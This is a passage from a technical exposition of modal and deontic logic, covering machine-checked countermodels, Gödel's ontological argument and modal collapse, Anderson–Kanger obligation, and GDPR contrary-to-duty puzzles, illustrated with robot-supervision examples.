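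Each proof that one logic is strictly stronger than its neighbour began by conjecturing the opposite. For K4 and K, the false conjecture was that every relation is transitive. Nitpick, a program that searches for small finite countermodels, found one with two worlds, in which i1 accesses both worlds and i2 accesses only i1. Isabelle then verified that countermodels of this kind refute the conjecture and that a single world is not enough to do so.

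They did this for 25 of the cube's 26 lines, leaving out the line from T to S4. Three of the printed lemmas, for K4–K45, K5–K45 and K45–KB5, use seriality where transitivity seems to be meant. Isabelle accepted them because they are true as written, but the one-world model printed for K5–K45 does not separate those two logics. A person still has to check that the statement proved in a proof assistant is the intended one. The table corrects the three lemmas and adds the line from T to S4.

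| Fewest worlds needed | Neighbouring logics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K–D, K4–D4, K5–D5, K45–D45, KB–DB, KB5–S5 | One world with no arrows meets every condition except seriality and reflexivity |
| 2 | K–K4, K–K5, K–KB, K4–K45, K45–KB5, KB–KB5, D–D4, D–D5, D–DB, D–T, D4–D45, D4–S4, D45–S5, DB–B, T–B, S4–S5 | For K4–K45, w0 accesses w1 and there are no other arrows |
| 3 | K5–K45, D5–D45, T–S4, B–S5 | For K5–K45, w0 accesses only w1, while w1 and w2 access themselves and each other |

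The frame for the faulty robot, in which w0 accesses w1 and w1 accesses itself, separates K45 from KB5. Alfred's ring of four worlds separates B from S5, but w0, w1 and w3 are enough to separate them.

Isabelle verifies the whole document in under 60 seconds on a computer of that period. An earlier project by Florian Rabe and colleagues needed several days of computing, but it used first-order provers and addressed a more general problem.

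### The argument and its one modal step

Gödel showed a brief sketch of his argument to the logician Dana Scott in 1970, and Scott soon presented a slightly modified version in a seminar. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) examines both Scott's version and the manuscript later found among Gödel's papers.

The only undefined notion is that of a positive property, which Gödel described as positive in a moral and aesthetic sense. Scott's version has three definitions:

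- A God-like being has every positive property.
- An essence of a thing is a property that it has and that necessarily implies all its other properties.
- A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences has an instance at every accessible world.

It also has five axioms, which hold at every world:

- A1: for every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- A2: a property that a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
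- A3: being God-like is positive.
- A4: a positive property is necessarily positive.
- A5: necessary existence is positive.

Let g be the sentence "a God-like being exists". The argument then runs as follows.

1. Every positive property has an instance at some accessible world. If one had none, it would necessarily imply every property, so by A2 every property and its negation would be positive, contrary to A1.
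2. ◊g, by step 1 and A3.
3. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Suppose such a being has property Y. Then Y is positive, because otherwise its negation would be positive and the being would have that instead. By A4, Y is positive at every accessible world, so every God-like being there has it.
4. g → □g. By A5 a God-like being has necessary existence, so by step 3 there is a God-like being at every accessible world.
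5. ◊□g, by steps 2 and 4.
6. g, by axiom B in the form ◊□p → p.
7. □g, by steps 4 and 6.

Only step 6 needs a logic stronger than K, so people who reject axiom 4 because of the Woody the table example can still accept the argument's logic.

### Which of the fifteen logics are enough

Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, translated the 2025 study into Lean, another proof assistant, with the AI system Claude helping to write the proofs. Lean checks every proof and can list the axioms it uses. The proof of □g uses symmetry but not reflexivity or transitivity, and the proof of ◊g uses no frame condition. However, each list describes only one proof, and a different proof might assume less. A countermodel is needed to show that □g does not follow from the premises in K.

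Benzmüller and Scott give a countermodel that Nitpick found. It has one individual and two worlds, i1 and i2. Each world accesses itself, and i2 also accesses i1, but i1 does not access i2. The individual is God-like only at i1. All five axioms hold, but □g is false at i2 because i2 accesses itself and has no God-like being. Since the accessibility relation is reflexive and transitive, the model also shows that S4 is not enough to prove □g either.

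Like B, axiom 5 leads to □g. It is equivalent to ◊□p → □p, which goes from step 5 directly to step 7. Because this skips step 6, g may not follow. The robot's frame gives an example. Suppose there is one individual, and a property is positive at either world exactly when the individual has it at w1. All five axioms hold, and the individual is God-like at w1 but not at w0. At w0 it is then true that a God-like being necessarily exists but false that one exists, which KD45 allows because it lacks T.

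These results settle all fifteen logics for Scott's axioms. The last column concerns modal collapse, p → □p for every p.

| Logics | □g follows | g follows | Modal collapse follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| KB, DB, B, KB5, S5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K5, D5, K45, D45 | Yes | No | No |
| K, D, T, K4, D4, S4 | No | No | No |

Adding D never changes the outcome, because ◊g already requires every world to access at least one world.

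### The contradiction in Gödel's manuscript

Gödel's 1970 definition of essence omits the requirement that a thing has its own essence, which makes his axioms inconsistent. The automatic prover LEO-II found the inconsistency. The proof uses Gödel's counterparts of A1, A2 and A5.

The empty property is one that nothing has at any world. It necessarily implies every property, so by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. A thing with necessary existence would then require something to have the empty property at every accessible world, which is possible only at a world with no accessible worlds.

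If some world accesses no world, every property necessarily implies every other there. By A2, all properties are positive at that world, which contradicts A1. If every world accesses at least one world, nothing has necessary existence anywhere, so necessary existence is the empty property. By A5 the empty property is positive, so by A2 every property is positive, which again contradicts A1.

Since the proof works in K, the axioms are inconsistent in every logic of the cube, and only changing the premises can remove the inconsistency. Scott had added the missing clause because it seemed natural to him, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction. According to Benzmüller and Scott, earlier notes by Gödel also contain the clause, and it is unclear whether he meant to leave it out.

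### Modal collapse

Scott's axioms are consistent. Nitpick finds a model with one world and one God-like individual. But in KB they imply p → □p for every sentence p, which the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out in 1987:

1. Suppose p is true at w. By step 6 of the main argument, a God-like being exists at w.
2. That being has the property of being such that p. This is an odd property, which everything has where p is true and nothing has where p is false.
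3. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so it necessarily implies being such that p.
4. By step 7, a God-like being exists at every accessible world, so p is true at each of them.

Substituting ¬p for p in the modal collapse, p → □p, and taking the contrapositive gives ◊p → p, so whatever is possible is true. Seriality gives □p → ◊p. Together, the three implications make p, □p and ◊p equivalent.

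Modal collapse gives anyone who thinks that something could have gone differently a reason to reject the premises. If it rained this morning but might not have, p → □p is false, so at least one of the premises that imply it in KB is false, or axiom B is. Collapse also removes the difference between the argument's intermediate result ◊g and its conclusion □g. The intermediate result is supposed to be weaker, but after the collapse both are equivalent to g.

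A machine with such premises would conclude that the robot that didn't report its fault could not have reported it. The error would also affect any notion defined through necessity, including obligation as Anderson and Kanger define it. A consistency check would not catch this, because a model with a single world satisfies the premises. A designer should therefore also use the model finder to look for a model of the premises in which p → □p is false.

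Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026) defend the collapse in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, where they argue that Gödel wanted it. They cite a note in which he wrote that a principle of this form "should follow first from the existence of God". Critics object that the collapse rules out free will, but Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller reply that it does so only if the world is limited. On their reading, Gödel's one world is absolutely infinite and already contains all possibilities. They acknowledge that his axioms allow an infinite model but don't require one, and that absolute infinity has yet to be expressed in formal logic. Their reply may explain why Gödel accepted the collapse, but the formal system still doesn't distinguish "necessarily" from "actually".

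### The axiom behind the collapse

Odifreddi and Gomes argued in 2026 that collapse is unavoidable in any theory where the positive properties form an ultrafilter generated by God. Roughly, an ultrafilter is a collection that, for each property, contains either the property or its negation but not both. It also contains whatever its members imply and the conjunction of any two members, and it excludes the empty property. Benzmüller disproves the claim with a small S5 model in *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026).

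The model has two worlds, each accessible from itself and the other, and one individual, who exists at both. A property is positive at a world exactly when the individual has it there. The individual is therefore God-like at both worlds, so □g is true, and the positive properties form an ultrafilter at each world. Let q be true only at the second world. Then q → □q is false there, so modal collapse does not hold.

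A4 fails in this model, because being such that q is positive at the second world but not at the first. Benzmüller proves that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter at each world, A4 and collapse are equivalent, even in K:

- From A4 to collapse: being such that p is positive exactly where p is true, since a property without instances at a world cannot be positive there. If p is true at w, this property is positive at w, and by A4 it is positive at every accessible world. So p is true at all of them.
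- From collapse to A4: apply p → □p to the sentence "X is positive".

Other versions of the argument avoid collapse without dropping A4. Srećko Kovač keeps Gödel's axioms but restricts which expressions define properties, so "being such that p" no longer defines one. C. Anthony Anderson drops half of A1 and changes the definitions of "God-like" and "essence". Melvin Fitting applies positivity to sets of individuals rather than to concepts, which can pick out different individuals at different worlds. Anderson's and Fitting's versions still prove that a God-like being necessarily exists. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller object that weakening the premises admits models in which God is no longer the maximum Gödel had in mind.

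### Premises that make K enough

In the 2020 paper, Benzmüller replaced Scott's five axioms with three and kept the definition of "God-like":

- Being identical to oneself is positive, and being different from oneself is not.
- If a positive property implies another, either necessarily or just as things stand, the other is positive too.
- The conjunction of any collection of positive properties is positive.

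Being God-like is the conjunction of all positive properties, so it is positive. Suppose some world had no God-like being. Then, at that world, being God-like would imply every property, including being different from oneself, so that property would be positive too. This contradicts the first axiom, so every world has a God-like being and □g is true. The proof uses no frame condition, and collapse does not follow.

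The gain comes from a stronger premise. Scott's A2 implies that every positive property could have an instance, but the new second axiom, together with the first, implies that every positive property has an actual instance at every world. Someone who doubts that God exists has little reason to accept both this and the claim that being God-like is positive.

Benzmüller discusses an even smaller version in the 2026 reply to Odifreddi and Gomes. It assumes only that the properties shared by all God-like beings form a filter at each world. Unlike an ultrafilter, a filter need not contain, for each property, either that property or its negation. Benzmüller acknowledges that this assumption in effect postulates that a God-like being exists. In K it implies □g but not ◊g, because a world may have no accessible worlds. In D or T it also implies ◊g, still without modal collapse.

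With a different change, the collapse also occurs in K. Gödel's manuscript has an axiom about the conjunction of two positive properties, and a footnote extends it to any number of properties. Scott replaced this axiom with A3. When Benzmüller and Scott replaced A3 with the extended axiom, Nitpick no longer found countermodels in S4, but the provers found no proof either.

Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, found the proof, which works in K. Because "any number" includes none, the axiom can be applied, at a world without a God-like being, to a collection that is empty there. This makes "being such that there is no God-like being" positive. That property necessarily implies not being God-like, which is therefore positive too. But being God-like is positive, which contradicts A1. So every world has a God-like being, and both □g and collapse follow without symmetry. Benzmüller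 found this use of an empty conjunction too easy to be convincing and required at least two different properties. The result for Scott's version still holds.

The paper also examines a weakness of the embedding. Higher-order logic can express properties, such as "being at world w", that the argument's modal language cannot. A prover that uses such a property may prove something that does not follow in the modal logic. Benzmüller checked which properties and propositions the proofs substituted for variables, and found that every result in the 2025 study has a proof that stays within the modal language.

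### When the tools find nothing

Sometimes the provers find no proof and Nitpick finds no countermodel. This happened with ◊g when Benzmüller and Scott repaired Gödel's definition of essence but left out the footnote that extends the conjunction axiom to more than two properties at a time.

Benzmüller later explained that there is a countermodel, but it is infinite. It has one world, whose individuals are the natural numbers, and its positive properties form an ultrafilter. Each positive property has instances, but no number has every positive property, so nothing is God-like. Nitpick could not find this countermodel because it searches only finite models, and ◊g is true in every finite model of these axioms. Benzmüller therefore had to construct the countermodel explicitly and verify it in Isabelle.

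More computing time often doesn't help. Benzmüller turned the 2025 study into 294 theorems for automatic provers and gave the provers only the axioms of each theory, without intermediate results. Together, six provers proved 227 theorems within ten seconds each. Raising the limit to sixty seconds added five. No program can decide every question in higher-order logic, whichever frame conditions we choose.

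### What deciding costs

Propositional modal logic has no quantifiers, and a program can always decide whether one of its formulas is satisfiable, meaning true at some world of some model. Such a program can also check inferences, because q follows from p if p ∧ ¬q is not satisfiable.

The amount of computation needed depends on the logic. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. It is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory. The hardest problems in each class are called complete. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

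Richard Ladner showed in 1977 that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for K, T and S4 but NP-complete for S5. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic*, traced the difference to axiom 5. For every combination of D, T, 4 and 5 added to K, the problem is NP-complete with 5 and PSPACE-complete without it. It is therefore PSPACE-complete for D, which is standard deontic logic, and NP-complete for KD45.

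*Complexity through Translations for Modal Logic with Recursion* (2022) gives a longer list that includes logics with axiom B. All six logics of the cube that contain 5 are NP-complete, while K, D, T, K4, D4, S4, KB and B are PSPACE-complete. The list does not cover DB.

Axiom 5 helps because it keeps models small. Halpern and Rêgo prove that if a formula of length n is satisfiable on a Euclidean frame, it is satisfiable in a model with at most n worlds. In this model, the starting world accesses some of the other worlds, and those other worlds all access themselves and each other. The robot's frame has this shape. A program can guess such a model and check it quickly. In K, a formula can instead force a branching tree of worlds that is exponentially larger than the formula. A program can save memory by exploring one branch at a time, but it may have to explore a great many branches.

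With several agents, each agent has its own □ and its own arrows, and the advantage of axiom 5 disappears. For two or more agents, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for every combination of D, T, 4 and 5. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved this in 1992 for multi-agent K, T, S4, KD45 and S5, according to *Complexity results for modal logic with recursion via translations and tableaux* (2023). In S5, a single agent's arrows never lead out of one group of worlds. But when the robot's and the supervisor's arrows alternate, as in "the robot knows that the supervisor knows that the robot knows", each step can lead to a new group, so models can branch as they do in K. A supervisor program that tracks what two robots know therefore has to solve a PSPACE-complete problem, even if it uses S5 for both.

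## Anderson and Kanger's definition of obligation by necessity

A system that reasons about what a machine ought to do usually also has to reason about what the machine can do. Its designer could choose separate logics for necessity (□) and obligation (O), but a single choice can settle both if obligation is defined in terms of necessity. The American logician Alan Ross Anderson and the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger independently proposed such a definition in the 1950s. Leibniz had already described the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do, as Stef Frijters explains in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023).

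### The constant d

Kanger starts with a logic of necessity and adds a sentence d, which means "all normative demands are met". The axiom ◊d guarantees that it is possible to meet all the demands together. O and P then become abbreviations:

- Op stands for □(d → p), so p is obligatory when it is true at every accessible world where all demands are met.
- Pp stands for ◊(d ∧ p), so p is permitted when it is true at some accessible world where all demands are met.

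Anderson instead used a sentence s about a penalty. In this version, which Smiley (1964) describes in *Relative necessity*, an action is obligatory if omitting it entails the penalty. Formally, Op is □(¬p → s), and the axiom is ¬□s. If s is ¬d, Anderson's definition is equivalent to Kanger's, because ¬p → ¬d is equivalent to d → p.

Anderson at first took s to mean something like "the sanction has been invoked" or "there is a liability to sanction". The second reading is better for a designer. If s meant that a penalty had actually been imposed, a single accessible world where the robot fails to report and goes unpunished would make □(¬p → s) false, and the robot would have no duty to report.

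In the robot example, suppose that w0 and w1 are each accessible from both worlds, so that □ obeys S5. Suppose also that p (the robot reports the fault) and d are both true only at w1. Then Op is true at w0, although p is false there. Axiom T still holds for □, but it doesn't give Op → p, because Op requires p only at accessible worlds where d is true, and d is false at w0. A supervisor program can therefore use S5 for necessity and still detect the breach.

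### Three consequences

The following derivations need only K and ◊d. The first result is axiom D, Op → Pp:

1. Suppose Op and O¬p, which are □(d → p) and □(d → ¬p).
2. Then □¬d, because d would imply both p and ¬p.
3. This contradicts ◊d, so Op → ¬O¬p, which is Op → Pp.

What is necessary is obligatory, □p → Op:

1. p → (d → p), a law of propositional logic.
2. □(p → (d → p)), by necessitation.
3. □p → □(d → p), by distribution, which is □p → Op.

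What is obligatory is possible, Op → ◊p:

1. Suppose Op, which is □(d → p), and suppose that p is impossible, so □¬p.
2. Then □¬d, because d would imply p, which is false at every accessible world.
3. This contradicts ◊d, so Op → ◊p.

The last result is a version of "ought implies can". This principle has several readings, which we will need to separate when we discuss the hospital robots.

O also inherits the distribution axiom and the necessitation rule. If d → (p → q) and d → p are true at every accessible world, so is d → q, which gives distribution. If p is a theorem, then so is d → p, and therefore □(d → p), which gives necessitation. Together with D, distribution and necessitation give all of standard deontic logic (SDL).

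### How the logic of □ fixes the logic of O

If □ obeys only K, the theorems about O are exactly those of SDL. Adding T to □ changes the logic of O as well:

1. □(d → p) → (d → p), by T.
2. d → (□(d → p) → p), by rearranging step 1.
3. □(d → (□(d → p) → p)), by necessitation.

The last line is O(Op → p), the principle that duties ought to be fulfilled. SDL lacks this principle, so an axiom about necessity alone has added a law about duty.

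*義務論理体系と真理様相論理体系の関連* (Tabata [田畑], 1998) surveys these connections for the ten Smiley-Hanson systems of deontic logic, named after Timothy Smiley and William Hanson. Five of them correspond to alethic logics that include ◊d. The other five correspond to alethic logics without ◊d, and so lack axiom D. In the table, w has a deontic arrow to v when v is accessible from w and d is true at v. Op is true at w exactly when p is true at every world w has a deontic arrow to.

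| Logic of □, with ◊d added | Logic of O | Axioms added to SDL | Conditions on deontic arrows, besides seriality |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | OK+, which is SDL | None | None |
| T | OM+ | O(Op → p) | A world that receives an arrow has one to itself |
| S4 | OS4+ | O(Op → p), Op → OOp | As for T, and transitive |
| B | OB+ | O(Op → p), O(POp → p) | As for T, and if w has an arrow to v and v to u, then u has one to v |
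| S5 | OS5+, which is KD45 | Op → OOp, POp → Op | Transitive and Euclidean |

A designer who picks T, S4 or B for necessity gets OM+, OS4+ or OB+, respectively, as the logic of duty, and none of these is in the cube.

The S5 row has a short proof. Suppose that accessibility is an equivalence relation and that every world accesses some world where d is true. Then the deontic arrows meet the three conditions for KD45:

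- Seriality: every world has a deontic arrow to some world, because ◊d is true everywhere.
- Transitivity: if w has a deontic arrow to v and v has one to u, then u is accessible from w and d is true at u, so w has a deontic arrow to u.
- The Euclidean condition: if w has deontic arrows to v and u, then w is accessible from v by symmetry, so u is accessible from v by transitivity. Since d is true at u, v has a deontic arrow to u.

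So every theorem of KD45 holds for O. We must still show that no other purely deontic sentence becomes a theorem. Take any purely deontic sentence that KD45 does not prove. It is false at some world w of a model whose arrows are serial, transitive and Euclidean. Let C be the set of worlds to which w has an arrow, and discard every world except w and those in C. The sentence is still false at w, because each world in C has arrows to all of C and to nothing else. Now make all the remaining worlds accessible from each other, and let d be true exactly at the worlds in C. Accessibility is then an equivalence relation, ◊d is true everywhere, and the deontic arrows are the same as before. The sentence is therefore still false at w, so S5 with ◊d does not prove its translation.

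Tabata outlines proofs for all ten systems using similar constructions. For T and S4, for example, one adds an arrow from every world to itself and makes d true at the worlds that had an arrow pointing to them in the original model. Smiley had already proved six of the ten cases algebraically.

For many purposes it doesn't matter which row a designer picks. According to the textbook *Logic 2*, D and KD45 agree about every sentence in which no deontic operator is inside another. The other three logics lie between the two, so they agree too. A program whose rules and questions never nest O or P will draw the same purely deontic conclusions whichever of the five it uses.

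O(Op → p) rules out the workplace where robots ought to have a duty to report faults but have no such duty. T for □ also rules it out because it implies O(Op → p). A designer who uses the definition and wants to allow this case must therefore choose a □ for which □p does not imply p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether such a □ makes sense here, because if meeting all demands necessitates p, one expects p to be true when those demands are met. It concludes that the most plausible form of the definition has to treat SDL as too weak.

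S4 and S5 also make duties necessary. By axiom 4, □(d → p) implies □□(d → p), so Op → □Op. In S5, axiom 5 implies that if the robot does not have a duty, it could not have had it. These results are reasonable if □ ranges over situations governed by the same rules, but wrong if the program has to consider what would happen under different rules.

### When only one course of events is possible

The definition fails in a model where everything true is necessary. Suppose that p → □p holds for every p, as in the modal collapse of Gödel's argument, and that □ obeys T. Then:

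1. ¬d → □¬d, putting ¬d for p.
2. ◊d → d, the contrapositive of step 1.
3. d, by step 2 and the axiom ◊d.
4. □(d → p) is equivalent to d → p, by p → □p and T.
5. Op is equivalent to p, by steps 3 and 4.

This is deontic collapse, in which everything that happens is obligatory and nothing else is. The same equivalence ruined Mally's 1926 system. It also leaves nothing optional, since either p or ¬p is true and whichever is true is obligatory. In his book chapter *Deontic Logic*, Paul McNamara presents the result as the effect of determinism on the definition.

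Weakening the logic of □ to K does not help, because the other assumptions already imply T, □p → p. The axiom ◊d gives □p → ◊p, and p → □p gives ◊p → p.

A supervisor program that replays the robot's log has only one run to check, as does a deterministic simulator in which □ means "in every run from this starting state". If the robot does not report the fault in that run, ◊d still requires d to be true there, so the program derives that all demands were met and that the robot was obliged not to report. If the designer drops ◊d and makes d false in the run, d → q is true for every q, so everything is obligatory and nothing is permitted. Neither version can represent a robot that had a particular duty and neglected it.

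The model can represent the breach only if the robot reports the fault in some accessible world. A deterministic simulator can supply such a world if □ ranges over all the commands the robot's controller could have issued, instead of only the one it issued.

The axiom ◊d can also fail when there are many possible courses of events. Suppose □ means "settled, whatever anyone does now". *Logic 2* discusses an example from Arthur Prior in which Smith has been robbed and Jones can help. The robbery has happened in every world that is still open, so d is false in all of them, and the definition makes it obligatory to help Smith and also obligatory not to help him. *Logic 2* solves this by ranking the worlds and looking at the best ones that are still open, where Jones helps. The same difficulty affects any system that has to specify what to do after a breach, as data-protection rules do.

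### Separate operators and the bridges between them

A designer can instead give □ and O separate arrows, with S5 for □ and D for O. Necessity then implies truth, and O(Op → p) does not follow. The workplace example has a model in which □'s arrows run from every world to every world, while O's arrows form the same three-world chain as before.

Some recent work in AI does without Anderson's constant. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds a deontic accessibility relation to the Situation Calculus, a formalism for reasoning about how actions change a situation. It treats obligation as something that can vary from one situation to another. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) translates deontic sentences directly into answer set programming, a form of logic programming.

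When necessity and obligation have separate operators, the designer has to add bridge principles to connect them. The designer can choose among the bridge principles in the table, whereas all of them follow from Kanger's definition with S4 or S5. A world is "possible from w" if an arrow for □ goes from w to it.

| Bridge | In words | Condition on the arrows | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| □p → Op | What is necessary is obligatory | Every deontic arrow leads to a possible world | Misfortunes that nobody can now prevent become obligatory |
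| □(p → q) → (Op → Oq) | Whatever a duty necessarily brings with it is obligatory | The same | A guard's duty to know of a robbery makes the robbery obligatory |
| □(p ↔ q) → (Op ↔ Oq) | Necessarily equivalent sentences are equally obligatory | The same | A duty to report a fault makes the fault obligatory |
| Op → ◊p | What is obligatory is possible | At least one deontic arrow leads to a possible world | People can owe money that they cannot pay |
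| Op → □Op | Duties could not have been different | If v is possible from w, w has deontic arrows to all the worlds to which v has them | The rules could have been different |

If O obeys SDL, the claim that necessarily equivalent sentences are equally obligatory is as strong as □p → Op, even though it seems to say only that a duty does not depend on how it is worded. Let q be any logical truth. If p is necessary, then p and q are necessarily equivalent, so Op is equivalent to Oq. Oq is a theorem by the necessitation rule, so Op follows. Conversely, if □(p → q) holds, then □p → Op gives O(p → q), and distribution gives Op → Oq. The first three bridges are therefore equivalent given SDL.

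Suppose the robot's arm is already faulty and nobody can change this now. Let f be "the arm is faulty" and p be "the robot reports the fault". Since f is true at every accessible world, p is necessarily equivalent to f ∧ p. If the robot ought to report the fault, then O(f ∧ p) follows by the equivalence bridge, and Of, "the arm ought to be faulty", follows by SDL. A defender can reply that Of means only that the arm is faulty in the best worlds still open, which is true and harmless. But the reply works only if the program never treats Of as a goal, for example by keeping it in memory until a technician arrives to repair the arm.

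The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones accept a version of this principle that is relative to a context. If two sentences are true in the same worlds of a context, then either both are obligatory in that context or neither is. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) lists this among their conditions. This condition alone does not make settled facts obligatory, because it leaves open whether a sentence true throughout the context is obligatory there.

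The guard example is harder to answer by changing the bridges. If a guard ought to know that the bank is being robbed, SDL implies that the bank ought to be robbed. This derivation uses no bridge, because "what is known is true" is a theorem of any normal logic of knowledge. A designer who rejects this conclusion has to weaken O itself.

Anderson later tried replacing the conditional with that of relevant logic, in which "if A then B" requires a connection between A and B. Relevant logic therefore rejects p → (d → p), the first step in proving that what is necessary is obligatory. *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally* (Lokhorst 2006) studies the version in which Op means "d relevantly implies p". In this version, axiom B for duty, p → OPp, is a theorem, so if the robot keeps quiet about the fault, it ought to be permitted to do so. Several logicians have objected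 to this and related theorems. In general, these theorems cannot be derived if Op instead means "necessarily, d relevantly implies p".

Bridges can also cause deontic collapse in a language with names and descriptions. Dominik Pichler and Xavier Parent, in their chapter of the volume that Maranhão and colleagues edited, start from the observation that duties seem not to depend on how we refer to people. If the Pope ought to live a life of exceptional sanctity, and Jose is the Pope, then Jose ought to live such a life. Necessity is different, because 8 is necessarily 8 and the number of planets is 8, but there could have been a different number of planets. Now let t name something that necessarily exists, and suppose that p is true:

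1. t is identical to "the thing that is t and such that p", because p is true.
2. It is obligatory that t exists, by the bridge □p → Op.
3. It is obligatory that the thing that is t and such that p exists, by substituting the description for the name.
4. Op, because the existence of such a thing implies p.

So p → Op holds for any p. Op → p also follows, because if Op were true and p false, the first result would give O¬p, and D rules out having both Op and O¬p. Pichler and Parent keep the substitution but block the last step. In their semantics, a description inside an obligation can pick out a thing by what is true of it in one world, while the duty concerns what that thing does in another. A tyrant can then have a duty not to be a tyrant, even though nobody is both a tyrant and not a tyrant in the same world.

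Lokhorst also shows which bridge principles are enough to recover the definition. If □ obeys at least S4 and the language can generalise about all propositions, the main assumptions are □(p → q) → (Op → Oq), Op → □Op, O(Op → p), and the principle that if each of a collection of propositions is obligatory, it is obligatory that all of them are true. We can then define d as "every obligation is fulfilled" and prove that Op is equivalent to □(d → p). A designer who uses Kanger's definition with S4 or S5 for necessity must therefore accept all of these principles, and one who doubts any of them should keep the operators separate.

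### Does d already presuppose obligation?

In the definition, "all normative demands are met" seems to mean that all obligations are fulfilled. If so, the definition explains obligation in terms of obligation, although it is often called a reduction of deontic logic to alethic logic, which suggests that it explains obligation in terms of something else.

Other readings of d also have problems. If d means that circumstances are ideal, the definition may make generous acts obligatory, because ideal circumstances could include more than duty requires. Anderson's appeal to liability to sanction looks less circular, unless being liable to punishment means that others are permitted to punish. His reading may also be too narrow, because nobody seems to have a right to enforce some duties.

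Other logicians have read the constant as "the law", "what morality requires" or "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose". Lokhorst comments that most of these readings "sound like poetry rather than logic", and proves that in any of these systems where □ obeys T and the language can generalise about propositions, d is equivalent to "every obligation is fulfilled":

1. Suppose d is true, and Op is true for some p. Op is □(d → p), so by T, d → p is true, and therefore p is true. So every obligation is fulfilled.
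2. Suppose every obligation is fulfilled. Od is a theorem, because it stands for □(d → d). So d is true.

So d will be true at exactly the worlds where every obligation is fulfilled, whatever a designer intends it to mean. This supports the charge of circularity, at least when necessity implies truth. The charge may also apply to SDL, since its arrows lead to "acceptable" worlds. *Possible worlds semantics and deontic accessibility* argues that possible-worlds definitions of deontic notions are in general subtly circular.

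The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the definition is formally useful whether or not it explains what obligation is. The translation theorem holds whatever d means, so a theorem prover that can handle □ can also answer questions about O. In a supervisor program, d can be a flag that is true in a simulated run when the robot has broken none of the listed rules. Someone still has to write the rules, but the program can reason about them without any further account of duty.

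With a single d, a breach by one robot makes d false for all of them. Frijters avoids this by replacing d with a predicate Q, where Qa means that a is a good person. "a has an obligation that p" then becomes □(Qa → p), which is closer to Leibniz's original idea. Frijters proves that several logics with duties for named agents translate into ordinary modal logic in this way. These logics can express general rules such as "every parent of a sick child has a duty to care for it". A program that supervises many robots can use them to record which robot has failed in its duty.

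## Data-protection rules that say what to do after a breach

A supervisor program that detects a breach must work out what ought to happen next. Many rules specify this. For example, a borrower who returns a library book late must pay a fine, and a company that has handled personal data unlawfully must delete it. Duties that arise when someone breaches another duty are called contrary-to-duty obligations. SDL can describe the breach as Op ∧ ¬p, but it can fail when a rule attaches a new duty to the breach.

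### The rules in SDL

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, demonstrate the failure with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. They combine two of its rules with a contract and a fact:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully (Article 5), for example by getting the consent of the person concerned (Article 6).
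2. If the company has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase it without delay (Article 17).
3. Under an agreement with a customer, the company must keep the customer's data, provided that it processes the data lawfully.
4. The company has processed some of this data unlawfully.

The formal version has general rules for all data belonging to Europeans and applies them to one item, d1, which belongs to a European called Peter. Let c stand for "the company processes d1 lawfully" and e for "the company erases d1". For d1, the four premises amount to Oc, ¬c → Oe, O(c → ¬e) and ¬c.

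Benzmüller and colleagues had already embedded SDL in higher-order logic, so they could use the same tools that logicians applied to Gödel's argument. The model finder Nitpick found no model of the premises, and a prover used axiom D to derive a contradiction from them within a few milliseconds. The provers also derived that the company ought to erase d1, that it ought not to erase d1, and that someone ought to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the rules.

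Without the contract, the premises give only Oc and Oe, which are consistent. A team that tested only the two GDPR rules would therefore find no contradiction until someone added an obligation from another source.

### Chisholm's puzzle

Roderick Chisholm described this pattern in 1963. In his example, all four of these sentences are true:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
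- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let g be "Jones goes" and t be "Jones tells them". The most direct translation into SDL is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g, which leads to a contradiction:

1. O(g → t) → (Og → Ot), by distribution.
2. Ot, from step 1, O(g → t) and Og.
3. O¬t, from ¬g → O¬t and ¬g.
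4. Ot → ¬O¬t, by axiom D.
5. ¬O¬t, from steps 2 and 4, which contradicts step 3.

The data-protection premises have the same form, with c in place of g and ¬e in place of t.

This translation puts O in front of one conditional and inside the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what happens if we treat them alike:

| Position of O | "If he goes, he tells" | "If he doesn't go, he doesn't tell" | Result |
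|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Contradiction |
| In front of both | O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og |
| Inside both | g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | g → Ot follows from ¬g |

The contradiction disappears, but one of the sentences becomes redundant. The formula O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og by necessitation and distribution, because g → (¬g → ¬t) is a law of propositional logic. The formula g → Ot is true whenever g is false, whatever Jones ought to do.

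With O in front of both conditionals, O(¬c → e), the formula meant to express Article 17, is redundant because Oc already implies it. But Oc also implies O(¬c → r) for any r, including "the company sells the data". Worse, the premises still imply O¬e, so a company that followed the program would keep data that it must erase.

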